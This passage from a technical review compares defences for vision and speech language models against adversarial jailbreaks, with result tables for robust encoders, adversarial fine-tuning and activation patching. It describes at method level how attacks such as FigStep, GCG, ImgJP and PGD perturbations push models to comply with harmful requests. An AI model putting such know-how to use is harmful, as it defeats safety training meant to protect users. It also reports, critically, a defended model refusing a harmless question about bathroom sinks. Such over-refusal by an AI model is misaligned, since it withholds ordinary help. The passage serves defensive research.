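The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores of Malik and colleagues on clean images:

| Task | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning photographs (COCO) | 121.3 | 108.7 | 106.8 | 120.3 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 75.5 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 72.4 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 56.3 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
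| Questions from blind people (VizWiz) | 43.6 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Reading text in images (TextVQA) | 42.9 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 39.0 |
| Recognising which objects are present (POPE) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 83.4 |

Performance drops most on reading text in images. FARE loses more than a quarter of its accuracy on TextVQA but almost nothing on VizWiz. Someone who uses a model to read receipts or street signs would lose much more than the captioning score suggests. The POPE figures are F1 scores, which penalise a model both for reporting absent objects and for missing real ones. FARE and Sim-CLIP each lose at least nine points, so a model that resists perturbations better may also describe ordinary pictures less accurately.

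Training on ImageNet seems to explain much of the poor performance on reading tasks. AdvXLCLIP-H scored 42.3% on TextVQA, almost the same as ordinary CLIP, whereas AdvXL-H, which was also trained on ImageNet, scored only 21.0%. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to make an encoder preserve the shapes of letters. AdvXLCLIP-H also scored 122.7 on clean COCO images, slightly above ordinary CLIP. Good training data and a larger encoder can evidently prevent most of the loss in performance on these tasks, although a larger encoder takes more computation to run.

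Robust encoders also perform badly on foggy and low-contrast images. In tests by Malik and colleagues, the COCO score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L between the mildest and most severe fog. The corresponding losses for low contrast were 31%, 94% and 95%. The robust encoders did better with JPEG compression, where AdvXLCLIP-L lost 3% and ordinary CLIP lost 11%.

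An encoder trained to resist small perturbations may struggle with low contrast because it must also ignore small real differences between pictures. Suppose two pictures differ by less than 2ε at every pixel. A third picture halfway between them is within ε of both. An encoder that resists every perturbation of size ε must give the halfway picture nearly the same features as each of the others, so it can hardly tell the first two apart. Heavy fog and low contrast shrink the differences between objects and their background towards that size. If this is the main reason for the problem, better training data won't remove it, and it would often affect cameras on cars or outside buildings.

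### Why attack images follow the encoder

Two sets of experiments show that an attack image computed on one model works on another mainly when the two share an encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether attack images made on one model also work on another, using LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Both models use the same CLIP encoder, but they have different language models and different parts connecting vision to language. Attack images computed at 4/255 on OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 25.5, and images computed on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's from 79.7 to 8.3. When the researchers replaced the target model's encoder with FARE, the same images did almost no harm.

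Malik and colleagues ran the complementary test, using the same language model with different encoders. The table gives COCO scores at 8/255 for versions of LLaVA in which the team fine-tuned the whole language model.

| Images computed against | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
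| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Sharing a language model helped the attacker very little. This fits the finding that most of the damage enters through the encoder. The perturbation exploits patterns that one encoder responds to, and another encoder may not respond to them.

Adversarial images computed against FARE cut CLIP's score by almost two-thirds, but those computed against CLIP barely affect FARE. FARE began as a copy of CLIP and through training stopped responding to CLIP's most fragile patterns, so an attack that still works on FARE probably has to change features on which both encoders rely. Images computed against AdvXL lower CLIP's score much less, so an attack on a robust encoder doesn't always work well on other encoders.

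Images computed against one AdvXL encoder lowered the other's score by about 14% and FARE's by 15% to 18%. These figures hardly support the paper's claim of strong transfer between the two AdvXL encoders.

Swapping in an unusual encoder therefore defeats many ready-made attack images. But the weights of FARE and AdvXL are public, so an attacker who learns which encoder a system uses can compute new images against it. In that case, the relevant figures are those for images computed against the same encoder. Keeping ordinary CLIP alongside a robust encoder doesn't solve this, because an attacker can target CLIP instead.

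### Perturbations that unlock harmful answers

The tests so far measure how often perturbations lead to wrong descriptions. Attackers who want harmful answers often use much larger perturbations, because they don't need to hide the change.

In a small test by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 prompts when the image was clean. That rose to 24 with an attack budget of 16/255 and to 36 with 64/255. With FARE, the counts were 13, 15 and 23. At the smaller budget, FARE almost restored the model's normal behaviour, which still included answering about a third of the harmful prompts. A robust encoder can remove the effect of a perturbation, but it doesn't train the language model to refuse harmful prompts.

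Malik and colleagues ran a larger white-box test with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic language. They counted the answers that the classifier Detoxify rated as more likely toxic than not.

| Attack budget | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 |

At 16/255, every robust encoder cut the number of toxic answers by more than half. At 128/255, which is 32 times the budget used in its training, FARE produced more toxic answers than ordinary CLIP, while AdvXLCLIP-L still halved the count. Small differences in this table mean little because the search evidently misses some of the best attacks. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an ideal attacker would never do worse with more, yet the count for ordinary CLIP drops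 as the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255. The table also has no row for clean images, so it doesn't show how many toxic answers the prompts would have produced without an attack.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024) reported a better result for FARE at the largest budget, 128/255, in an earlier study, *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*. They tested a version of Sim-CLIP on LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. The average share of outputs with toxic attributes was 30.4% with ordinary CLIP, 15.2% with FARE and 14.2% with their own encoder. But they computed the adversarial images once, on a single surrogate model, and apparently did not recompute them for each robust encoder. Such images transfer poorly from CLIP to FARE, so this test would make almost any replacement encoder look robust. The white-box figures are a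 better guide to what a determined attacker could do. Hossain and Imteaj also found a weaker effect on images that themselves displayed harmful content.

### Removing unsafe content from the features

Another group of methods changes what the encoder passes on about a picture's content. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) aims to make CLIP's image and text encoders ignore inappropriate material while still registering the rest. Let u be an unsafe image and c(u) an ideal cleaned version with the unsafe material removed. In the notation used for FARE, the goal for the image encoder is roughly:

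E(u) ≈ E(c(u)) and E(c(u)) ≈ E₀(c(u))

The first condition trains the encoder to represent the unsafe image like its cleaned version. The second keeps the features of safe material unchanged, so existing models can use the new encoder without further training. The approach resembles FARE, with unsafe content in place of the perturbation.

It also has a similar drawback. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) report in *SafeR-CLIP* that earlier methods of this kind substantially reduced CLIP's general performance. They attribute this to pushing each unsafe concept towards a single predefined safe target, which may be far away in the feature space and distorts what lies between. SafeR-CLIP instead moves each unsafe concept to the nearest safe alternative. Compared with earlier methods, this recovered up to 8.0% of accuracy in classifying pictures without task-specific training, and they report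 that safety remained robust.

These encoders can address some semantic attacks that FARE isn't meant to stop, such as a violent or sexual picture that sets up a harmful request. They are less suited to harm that comes from combining an image with text. A photograph of household chemicals is harmless until the user asks how to make a poison from them, and the encoder doesn't receive that question. A language model that receives the features of a cleaned picture may also describe a scene that isn't there, with no sign that anything is missing. An accurate description or an open refusal would usually serve a content moderator or a doctor better. Neither of Safe-CLIP's conditions deals with computed perturbations, so an attacker with the weights may be able to restore the features that training removed.

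### Audio encoders

Very little comparable work exists for sound. No one appears to have published an adversarially trained encoder for an audio language model, although attackers already target the encoder, as the title of *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) indicates.

The closest work is *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), on encoders such as ImageBind and UniBind, which place images, sounds and other inputs in one shared feature space. At a budget of only 2/255, attacks cut UniBind's accuracy by 89% on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and by 95% on ImageNet.

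The defence leaves the encoder frozen and adds a small network after it for each type of input. The added networks make up less than 1% of the parameters. Each network first learns to reproduce the encoder's clean features, then trains on attacked inputs with one of three losses. One loss follows FARE and penalises the distance between the attacked and clean features. The largest gain in accuracy under attack at 4/255, across all types of input, was 47.3%, with clean accuracy about the same or better.

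This is not yet a defence for voice assistants. Recognising a dog's bark is a much simpler task than passing on every word of a spoken request. A network placed after a frozen encoder also receives only the encoder's features, so if an attack makes a bark produce exactly the same features as a siren, no later component can distinguish them.

FARE's loss is not specific to images, and Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that it could work for any model in which an intermediate layer links different types of input. A developer could in principle apply it to Whisper's encoder without changing the language model. However, this would train the encoder to resist only small changes to existing samples, not attacks such as AdvWave, which append new sound.

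## Adversarial training of the connector and the language model

A robust encoder limits how far a perturbation can move the features, but some movement still reaches the connector and the language model. Developers can train these later stages to tolerate it. They solve the same min-max problem as for an encoder, except that they compute each perturbation against the whole model, then adjust the weights so that the model still gives the desired answer y.

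When developers train an encoder with FARE, the simulated attacker moves the features as far as possible. Here the attacker tries to make y unlikely, so it concentrates on the feature changes that affect the answer. This produces more relevant training examples, but each gradient has to pass through the language model, which in LLaVA-1.5 is more than 20 times the size of the encoder.

The developer also has to choose the target output y. If y is a correct caption, the model learns to describe attacked pictures accurately. If y is a refusal, it learns to refuse harmful requests whatever picture comes with them. The second goal has proved much easier to reach.

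### ProEAT: matching features, then learning to refuse

ProEAT, which its developers later renamed E²AT, leaves the encoder alone and trains the connector and the language model. Its connector training resembles FARE, one stage further along. PGD looks for the perturbation that moves the connector's output furthest, and training then reduces that movement:

L_connector = ‖C(E(x + δ)) − C(E(x))‖²

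The developers compared ProEAT with Robust CLIP, an encoder trained with FARE, on LLaVA-1.5 using two semantic attacks. FigStep writes a harmful question on a plain white image and asks the model to answer it. The query-relevant attack puts harmful keywords into a generated picture. The ProEAT results apparently come from training the connector alone.

| Defence | FigStep success (%) | Query-relevant success (%) | Accuracy on ordinary questions (%) |
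|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 | 55 |
| Robust CLIP | 34 | 25 | 50 |
| ProEAT | 4 | 16 | 53 |

The ProEAT paper concludes that training the connector protects better than hardening the encoder. The test doesn't support so general a claim, because neither attack contains a perturbation and FARE, the hardened encoder, was not designed to stop attacks without one.

It is also unclear why feature matching should help here, since nothing in the loss teaches the model to refuse. One possibility is that the connector passes on less of the text in the image. As written, the formula takes both sets of features from the connector being trained, so a connector that gave every image the same output would score perfectly. The accuracy figures rule out such a collapse, but a partial loss of fine detail would make any written question, harmful or not, harder to read. Testing the model on ordinary text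 in images would show whether this has happened.

The full method does teach refusal. For each harmful question, the developers compute a perturbed image and a text suffix, a string of odd-looking word pieces that makes a harmful answer more likely. They then train the connector and the language model together to refuse the question when it comes with that image and suffix. They also train on ordinary examples, with clean images and normal answers, to keep the model useful.

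The balance between the two goals changes during training. Let A_normal and A_adv be moving averages of the recent losses on ordinary and attacked examples. The weights are:

W_normal = A_normal / (A_normal + A_adv) and W_adv = A_adv / (A_normal + A_adv)

If the averages are 0.5 and 1.5, attacked examples get three-quarters of the weight. The goal that is going worse gets more weight, within fixed limits. In a short trial on Bunny, a model with about 4 billion parameters, the average attack success rate was 7% with changing weights and 6% without them. Accuracy was 54.7% with them and 52.3% without, so their benefit is small at best.

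A further term is meant to keep the model's behaviour stable by comparing the current losses with those of a reference model. But if the reference model and the loss weights stay fixed during an update, subtracting the reference losses doesn't change the gradient, so the term only makes each step larger.

Across five types of attack, the full method lowered LLaVA's average attack success rate from 45.2% to 5.4%, while Robust CLIP lowered it to 43.8%. The figures for individual attacks are less reliable. For what seems to be the same LLaVA model, with an accuracy of 57.7% each time, the developers report different success rates for FigStep and the query-relevant attack in three comparisons: 18% and 0%, 4% and 16%, and 7% and 27%.

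The wording of the refusals affected ordinary users. When the developers trained LLaVA to give one fixed apology, it often apologised when asked legitimate questions, and accuracy was 50.5%. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, accuracy was 57.7%. The developers did not measure how often the model refused benign requests.

### Training for correct answers

Malik and colleagues set the harder goal of training LLaVA to give the right caption or answer for perturbed images. They froze the encoder and trained the connector and language model, using three steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The table shows average scores on clean images and under their strongest attack at 8/255.

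| Encoder and training | Captioning, clean | Captioning, attacked | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, standard | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, standard | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training nearly halved the clean captioning score and gave no protection. Malik and colleagues suggest that it destabilised the link between images and language. One simple explanation is that the attacker can change CLIP's features so much that they no longer indicate what is in the picture. The language model is then trained to produce correct captions from misleading features, and it can lower its training loss by relying less on the image and guessing common captions. This would also worsen its captions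 for clean images.

With a robust encoder, the features still carry useful information under attack, and the later stages can learn to make better use of it. The gain was modest for captioning and clearer for question answering, where VQAv2 accuracy under attack rose by 2.6 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255, 3.2 at 4/255 and 5.2 at 8/255. Training with five attack steps gave slightly lower scores than training with three.

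Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), a separate group, found the same dependence on the encoder. In *Double Visual Defense*, they trained their own robust version of CLIP and then applied adversarial training to the whole of LLaVA. They got what they call a completely crashed model when they started from ordinary CLIP, but starting from their robust encoder raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, a larger gain than Malik and colleagues report.

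These models also lost more clean performance, with VQAv2 accuracy falling from 74.8% to 69.5% and the COCO captioning score from 120.1 to 108.6. They were trained against a stronger attack, with five steps at 8/255. A version trained with three steps at 4/255 lost only one point of clean VQAv2 accuracy, but its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 43.9%. Developers can evidently choose how much clean performance to trade for robustness by adjusting the training attack.

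Wang and colleagues also ran attacks meant to make the model output an exact sentence. At 16/255, images computed against their most robust models seemed to contain parts of that sentence as visible writing. An attacker who can no longer exploit meaningless patterns may have to put readable content into the picture, which is closer to a semantic attack. Wang and colleagues suggest training on images that contain misleading text as a further defence, but did not try it.

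### Why freezing the encoder helped

Malik and colleagues also updated the robust encoder during adversarial training. Under their strongest attack, the captioning score was 35.1, compared with 43.5 when the encoder stayed frozen and 41.6 with no adversarial training of the later stages. Performance on clean inputs rose slightly.

Their explanation is that the new training damages robust features the encoder had already learned. LLaVA's instruction data are far smaller than AdvXLCLIP-L's original training collection, and three-step PGD is a fairly weak attack. An unfrozen encoder can fit this narrower task by recovering details that help on clean images, even if they are easy to manipulate. The small rise in clean performance fits this account. Freezing the encoder prevents it from losing robustness in this way, and the connector and language model then adapt to features that are already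 fairly stable.

Wang and colleagues updated their encoder at one-twentieth of the learning rate they used for the rest of the model, and still improved robustness. Small, slow changes to an encoder may therefore be safe, particularly when the training attack is strong. They did not test a frozen encoder, which might have done better. Freezing the encoder is the safer choice for a developer starting from a public robust one, and it needs less memory.

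### Do the results conflict?

ProEAT apparently succeeds with an ordinary encoder, but Malik and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ordinary encoder fails completely. The two results are compatible because the models had to perform different tasks.

Suppose a user types a request for instructions to make a weapon and attaches a perturbed photograph. The language model needs only the typed words to refuse, and the perturbation does not change them, so the model can learn to ignore the image features. But it cannot ignore them if the user asks what the photograph shows, because they are then its only source of information.

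ProEAT's developers tested it against perturbations from attackers who knew about the defence. Out of 100 attempts on LLaVA, the number that produced harmful answers fell from 68 to 2 for BAP, which attacks the image and the prompt together, and from 98 to 8 for GCG, which computes a text suffix. These figures don't measure whether the model could still describe the attacked images, and Malik and colleagues' results suggest that it could not.

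The effects on clean images also differ. ProEAT kept LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions about the same or raised it slightly, but clean performance collapsed in Malik and colleagues' experiment. The training data probably explain much of the difference. ProEAT also trains on ordinary examples with clean images, whereas the objective that Malik and colleagues give contains only perturbed images. Adding clean examples might have prevented the collapse, but it would not restore information that an attack removes from the features.

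VLGuard fine-tunes a model on harmful images and questions paired with safe answers, without computing perturbations. In the ProEAT comparison, it cut the success rates of two semantic attacks, FigStep and the query-relevant attack, to 0% on LLaVA. Training on examples of refusal can evidently stop these attacks without adversarial training.

### SafeMLLM: perturbing the language model's input directly

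Computing image perturbations takes time because each step runs the encoder and then the language model, which must process hundreds of image vectors. SafeMLLM, introduced in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by using no image during the attack. It places eight adjustable vectors before the harmful question, where an image would normally go, and eight after it, where an attacker might add a suffix.

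Let P be these 16 vectors, q the harmful question, c the opening of a compliant answer and r a refusal. Each round of training has two steps. The team first adjusts P for 40 steps while the model stays fixed, to minimise:

L_attack = −log p(c | P, q) − λ · log σ[ log p(c | P, q) − log p(r | P, q) ]

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.1. The first term makes compliance likely, and the second makes it more likely than refusal. Yin and colleagues avoided simply lowering the probability of the refusal, which can push the model into producing nonsense.

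The next step fixes P and trains the connector and language model on the same loss with c and r swapped, so that the model learns to refuse. Another loss, on ordinary questions about images, preserves performance in normal use. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

SafeMLLM's 16 vectors are an imperfect substitute for an image. A real attacker controls far more vectors, 576 in LLaVA-1.5, but is limited to those the encoder and connector can produce, while SafeMLLM's can take any value. In practice, training on the substitute worked about as well as training on images. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, an image attack called ImgJP succeeded in 6% of cases after SafeMLLM and in 5% after a version trained on perturbed pixels.

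Yin and colleagues tested six attacks on six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the two LLaVA models. CAT, a method for text-only models, trains only the language model against perturbed word vectors.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | No defence | VLGuard | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Pixels, to make the model comply | 67.0 | 62.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
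| VAA | Pixels, to make toxic text likely | 48.8 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| GCG | Adds a computed text suffix | 63.0 | 52.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Adds fluent text found by search | 82.5 | 71.0 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| FigStep | Writes the question in the image | 43.0 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Puts harmful keywords in the image | 25.3 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |

VLGuard stops the two semantic image attacks but barely affects ImgJP or GCG, so training against a computed attack adds protection that examples of refusal alone do not. Surprisingly, CAT stops most image perturbations on LLaVA even though it never trains on images. This supports the idea that a model can refuse based on the typed question and disregard a corrupted image. CAT's protection was less consistent elsewhere, and ImgJP still succeeded in half of attempts on the larger MiniGPT-v4 model.

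The attackers had the weights of the defended models, and the image attacks had no limit on perturbation size. But ImgJP ran for only 100 steps and had to find one image that worked for many questions not used to compute it. Yin and colleagues did not try a longer attack with a fresh image for each question. Since Schlarmann and colleagues found that short attacks can greatly understate a robust encoder's weaknesses, the rates may not stay near zero under such a test.

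SafeMLLM mostly preserved normal performance. On MM-Vet, the smaller LLaVA model scored 32.5 with SafeMLLM and 32.2 without it. Some other models became worse at reading text from images, which isn't apparent from their total scores. The smaller InstructBLIP model's score for this skill fell from 22.6 to 13.5, although its total hardly changed.

Some models needed the ordinary examples in training. Without them, graded answer quality fell from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10 on MiniGPT-v4 and from 7.34 to 1.97 on InstructBLIP, in the 13-billion-parameter versions. LLaVA's score fell only from 7.45 to 7.29. One model trained without them declined, on safety grounds, to say how many sinks were in a bathroom. Yin and colleagues did not report refusal rates for harmless requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal would be most likely.

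### Adversarial training for speech

SafeMLLM covers only images and text. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) applies adversarial training to models that take spoken questions and answer in text. The language models in these systems are small, with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters.

The team used synthetic voices to make four hours of harmful questions and up to 150 hours of harmless ones. Training passes alternated between the two sets. On the harmful set, the team perturbed each recording to make the model comply, then trained the model to refuse the perturbed recording. On the harmless set, the team trained the model to answer the questions. For the larger model, each perturbation took 50 steps.

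Alexos and colleagues did not limit the size of the noise they added to the speech, because it stayed barely perceptible without a limit. The speech had more than 100,000 times the power of the noise.

They compared the result with the original model and with one that had ordinary safety tuning on the same harmful questions. These are the percentages for the larger model:

| Training | Safe answers, no attack | Safe answers, under attack | Relevant answers |
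|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 59.1 | 12.1 | 78 |
| Safety tuning | 97.0 | 48.5 | 83 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 71.2 | 86 |

Safety tuning makes the model almost perfectly safe on clean recordings, but about half of attacks still succeed. Adversarial training lowers this to between a quarter and a third. The test had only 66 questions, so the advantage over safety tuning is 15 answers. The test attack used the same method, step size and number of steps as the training attack, which favours the defence. The language model that judged the answers flagged only 65% of those that people had labelled unsafe, so the true safety rates may be lower.

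The results of adversarial training depended heavily on the amount of harmless speech used. With 25 hours, the larger model was safe under attack only 18.2% of the time, well below the rate for ordinary safety tuning. Its rate rose to 60.6% with 50 hours and 71.2% with 150. The smaller model did best with 50 hours, at 33.3%, and fell to 19.7% with 150. Some of the improvement may come from the mixture of harmless and harmful speech itself, so a fairer comparison would give the safety-tuned models the same mixture.

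The effect on ordinary users is uncertain. The high relevance figures appear to come from attacked harmful questions, where a suitable refusal can count as relevant. Alexos and colleagues do not report how often the model refuses benign questions, and they tested only questions spoken in synthetic voices.

### Training costs

SafeMLLM needs the least computation. Yin and colleagues trained each model in about four hours on one A100 GPU, using 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary examples. A round of training took 20.7 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, compared with 84.4 seconds when training used perturbed pixels. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the times were 38.7 and 263.6 seconds. At those rates, the full 250 rounds on the larger model take less than three hours with SafeMLLM and more than 18 with perturbed pixels.

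Training for correct answers takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder of their most robust LLaVA for about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, then ran the model's adversarial stage for about a day and a half on 32 processors. Malik and colleagues skipped the encoder training by using a public robust encoder, but their three attack steps still roughly quadruple the gradient calculations per update. They also tried adversarial training during LLaVA's earlier stage, when only the connector learns. The captioning score under attack fell from 43.5 to 42.0, and accuracy on questions rose from 30.2% to 30.7%. They judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

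For speech, Alexos and colleagues used eight processors with 24 GB of memory each and trained for 100 passes over the data, half of them adversarial. Attacks of 50 steps are practical partly because the model is small and the harmful recordings total only four hours. None of these methods noticeably slows the finished model, since they change its weights and add no checks.

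## Patching activations in the encoder or the language model: a direct comparison on speech

The defences described so far differ in method as well as location, so comparing their results can't show how much location matters. Djanibekov and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of location with SPIRIT, a defence for speech models. They made the same three kinds of change to the activations of Qwen2-Audio, once in the encoder and once in the language model, and tested both versions against the same attack.

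### The attacked recordings

SPIRIT used 246 harmful requests in eight categories, including drugs, hacking and firearms. Three synthetic voices, one male and two female, read the requests aloud. For each recording, SPIRIT ran up to 1,000 steps of PGD to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to help, with the perturbation limited to 0.05, or about 13/255.

The attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio averaged 79.5% and varied little by voice. It was 76.0% for the male voice, and 80.3% and 82.1% for the two female voices.

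The perturbation also garbled some dangerous words. Whisper mistranscribed 6% to 17% of the words in the attacked recordings, depending on the category, and in one case transcribed "bomb" as "van". Random noise at 25/255, about twice the attack's limit, caused an error rate of at most 4%. Qwen2-Audio's encoder comes from Whisper, so the attack may work partly by keeping such words out of the encoder's features. The answer can still be about bombs because the opening the attacker forces the model to produce often repeats the request.

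### Finding the neurons that react to noise

Both networks contain many neurons, simple units that each produce one number for every position in the sequence. Djanibekov and colleagues hypothesised that attacks work through a minority of neurons that are unusually sensitive to noise. They looked at neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. For each neuron i, they compared its activation aᵢ on the attacked recording x + δ with its activation on the clean recording x, and averaged the absolute difference over all N positions:

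sᵢ = (1/N) · Σₙ |aᵢ(x + δ, n) − aᵢ(x, n)|

They then ranked the neurons by this score and changed only the top k%, trying values of k from 0.1 to 20. Choosing neurons by score blocked attacks with fewer changes than choosing them at random, which gives the hypothesis some support.

They tried three ways of changing the selected neurons:

- Activation patching replaces each activation with the same neuron's activation on a clean copy of the recording. An operator rarely has a clean copy, so in practice a denoiser has to produce an approximate one.
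- Bias addition adds 1 to each activation.
- Neuron pruning sets each activation to zero.

The table follows one neuron through all three, using invented numbers and a recording with only four positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average distance from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Attacked recording | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
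| Patched from the clean recording | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Patched from a denoised copy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 1 added | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.70 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The neuron's sensitivity score is (1.2 + 0.3 + 1.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.85. If that puts it in the top k%, patching it from the clean recording completely removes the attack's effect on it. Setting its activation to zero also removes the effect, but it removes the neuron's normal contribution too. That loss is small here but would be large for a neuron whose usual activation is 3. Adding 1 moves this neuron further from its clean values and leaves the gap between attacked and clean activations unchanged, so it can help only by disrupting the attacker's precise calculation, much as random noise does.

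### How many attacks each version blocked

The next table gives the defence success rate in per cent, followed by a chat score for ordinary use. The chat score is GPT-4's average mark out of 10 for answers to open-ended questions about speech, music and other sounds. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio had a defence success rate of 20.5% and a chat score of 6.77.

| Change | Encoder: attacks blocked | Encoder: chat score | Language model: attacks blocked | Language model: chat score |
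|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, top 5% | 99.32 | 6.49 | 96.34 | 6.80 |
| Patching, top 10% | 99.86 | 6.41 | 98.51 | 6.83 |
| Patching, top 20% | 99.86 | 6.33 | 99.05 | 6.83 |
| Setting to zero, top 5% | 99.59 | 6.49 | 60.16 | 6.63 |
| Setting to zero, top 10% | 100 | 6.16 | 73.44 | 6.33 |
| Setting to zero, top 20% | 100 | 5.68 | 90.38 | 5.64 |
| Adding 1, top 0.1% (encoder) or 5% (language model) | 99.73 | 5.97 | 68.43 | 6.75 |
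| Adding 1, top 0.5% or 10% | 100 | 5.39 | 88.21 | 6.64 |
| Adding 1, top 1% or 20% | 100 | 5.04 | 97.43 | 5.83 |

Djanibekov and colleagues write that all three methods defend more strongly in the language model, but in their own results every encoder setting blocked more attacks than any language model setting. The difference is small for patching. Across 738 recordings (246 requests, each read in three voices), patching 10% of neurons let through about one attack in the encoder and 11 in the language model. For the other two methods, the difference is large at the lower settings.

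The advantage of patching in the language model is in the chat score. Patching there raised the score by up to 0.06 points over the undefended model, whereas patching in the encoder lowered it by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The small gain is probably chance, because the team used only a tenth of a benchmark with a little over 2,000 questions.

Comparing the encoder and the language model at equal percentages can be misleading, because the team did not scale the constant they added to each network. Adding 1 may be a very large change where activations are usually near 0.1 and a minor one where they are usually near 5. The pruning percentages are also uncertain. Djanibekov and colleagues list the encoder settings as 5%, 10% and 20% in the published paper but as 1%, 2% and 3% in a preprint, with identical scores. If the preprint is right, the encoder is even more sensitive to pruning than the published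 table suggests.

### What ordinary users lose

Djanibekov and colleagues tested the main versions on more everyday tasks. The table gives word error rates on the easier and harder portions of LibriSpeech, the chat score, and accuracy in choosing a speaker's emotion from seven options.

| Defence | Word error, easier speech (%) | Word error, harder speech (%) | Chat score | Emotion accuracy (%) |
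|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 | 27.36 |
| Denoising | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 | 25.71 |
| White noise, 5/255 | 7.25 | 21.30 | 5.96 | 24.71 |
| White noise, 15/255 | 15.56 | 40.64 | 5.47 | 19.54 |
| White noise, 25/255 | 27.88 | 58.10 | 5.25 | 15.59 |
| Encoder patching, 10% | 2.86 | 6.27 | 6.41 | 25.06 |
| Encoder, adding 1 to 0.1% | 85.93 | 90.68 | 5.97 | 22.07 |
| Language model patching, 5% | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 | 27.24 |
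| Language model patching, 20% | 3.66 | 6.69 | 6.83 | 26.55 |

The better location depends on the task. On clear speech, patching 10% of the encoder's neurons adds about two wrong words per thousand, and patching 5% of the language model's adds about five. For chat and emotion recognition, patching the encoder lowers both scores, while patching the language model barely lowers either.

On harder recordings, patching 5% of the language model gives fewer errors than patching the encoder, but lets through about 27 of the 738 attacks. Patching 20% of the language model brings safety closer to the level of encoder patching, but encoder patching then has the lower error rate on both the easier and the harder recordings. A transcription service would therefore do better with encoder patching, and a general voice assistant with language model patching.

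The denoiser may explain part of this pattern. In these usability tests, the replacement activations came from denoised recordings, and a denoiser can strip out music and background sounds that a chat question may be about. Patching the encoder carries this loss into everything downstream, whereas a patched language model still receives the encoder's full features of the original sound. Losing the background matters less for transcription, which needs only the words.

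White noise is much more damaging for speech than it was for images. Even at 5/255, it nearly triples the error rate on clear speech and quadruples it on harder speech. Stronger noise doesn't reliably improve safety. The defence success rate was 97.6% at 5/255, 98.6% at 15/255 and 95.9% at 25/255.

Adding 1 to the activations of 0.1% of the encoder's neurons made the model get about 86% of words wrong when transcribing clear speech. Its chat score was still 5.97, as good as with the mildest white noise. Some chat questions are about music or other sounds and don't depend on words, so a model can keep its chat score while losing most of its speech recognition. Encoder pruning could have the same problem. It looks as good as encoder patching in the first table and doesn't need a denoiser when the model is in use, but Djanibekov and colleagues report no transcription results for it.

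### Safety and usability came from different versions

The patching results combine two versions of the defence. To measure safety, the team took the replacement activations from the original recording, before the attacker altered it. To measure usability, they took them from a denoised copy of each ordinary recording. They wanted to study patching separately from the quality of the denoiser, which is reasonable in an experiment. But an operator doesn't have the original recording, so nobody could deploy the version that blocked 99.86% of attacks.

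The safety test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because Qwen2-Audio already refuses the clean recordings. The more activations the operator copies from a clean run, the more the attacked run resembles one that ends in refusal. The informative finding is how few neurons the operator has to patch to restore refusal.

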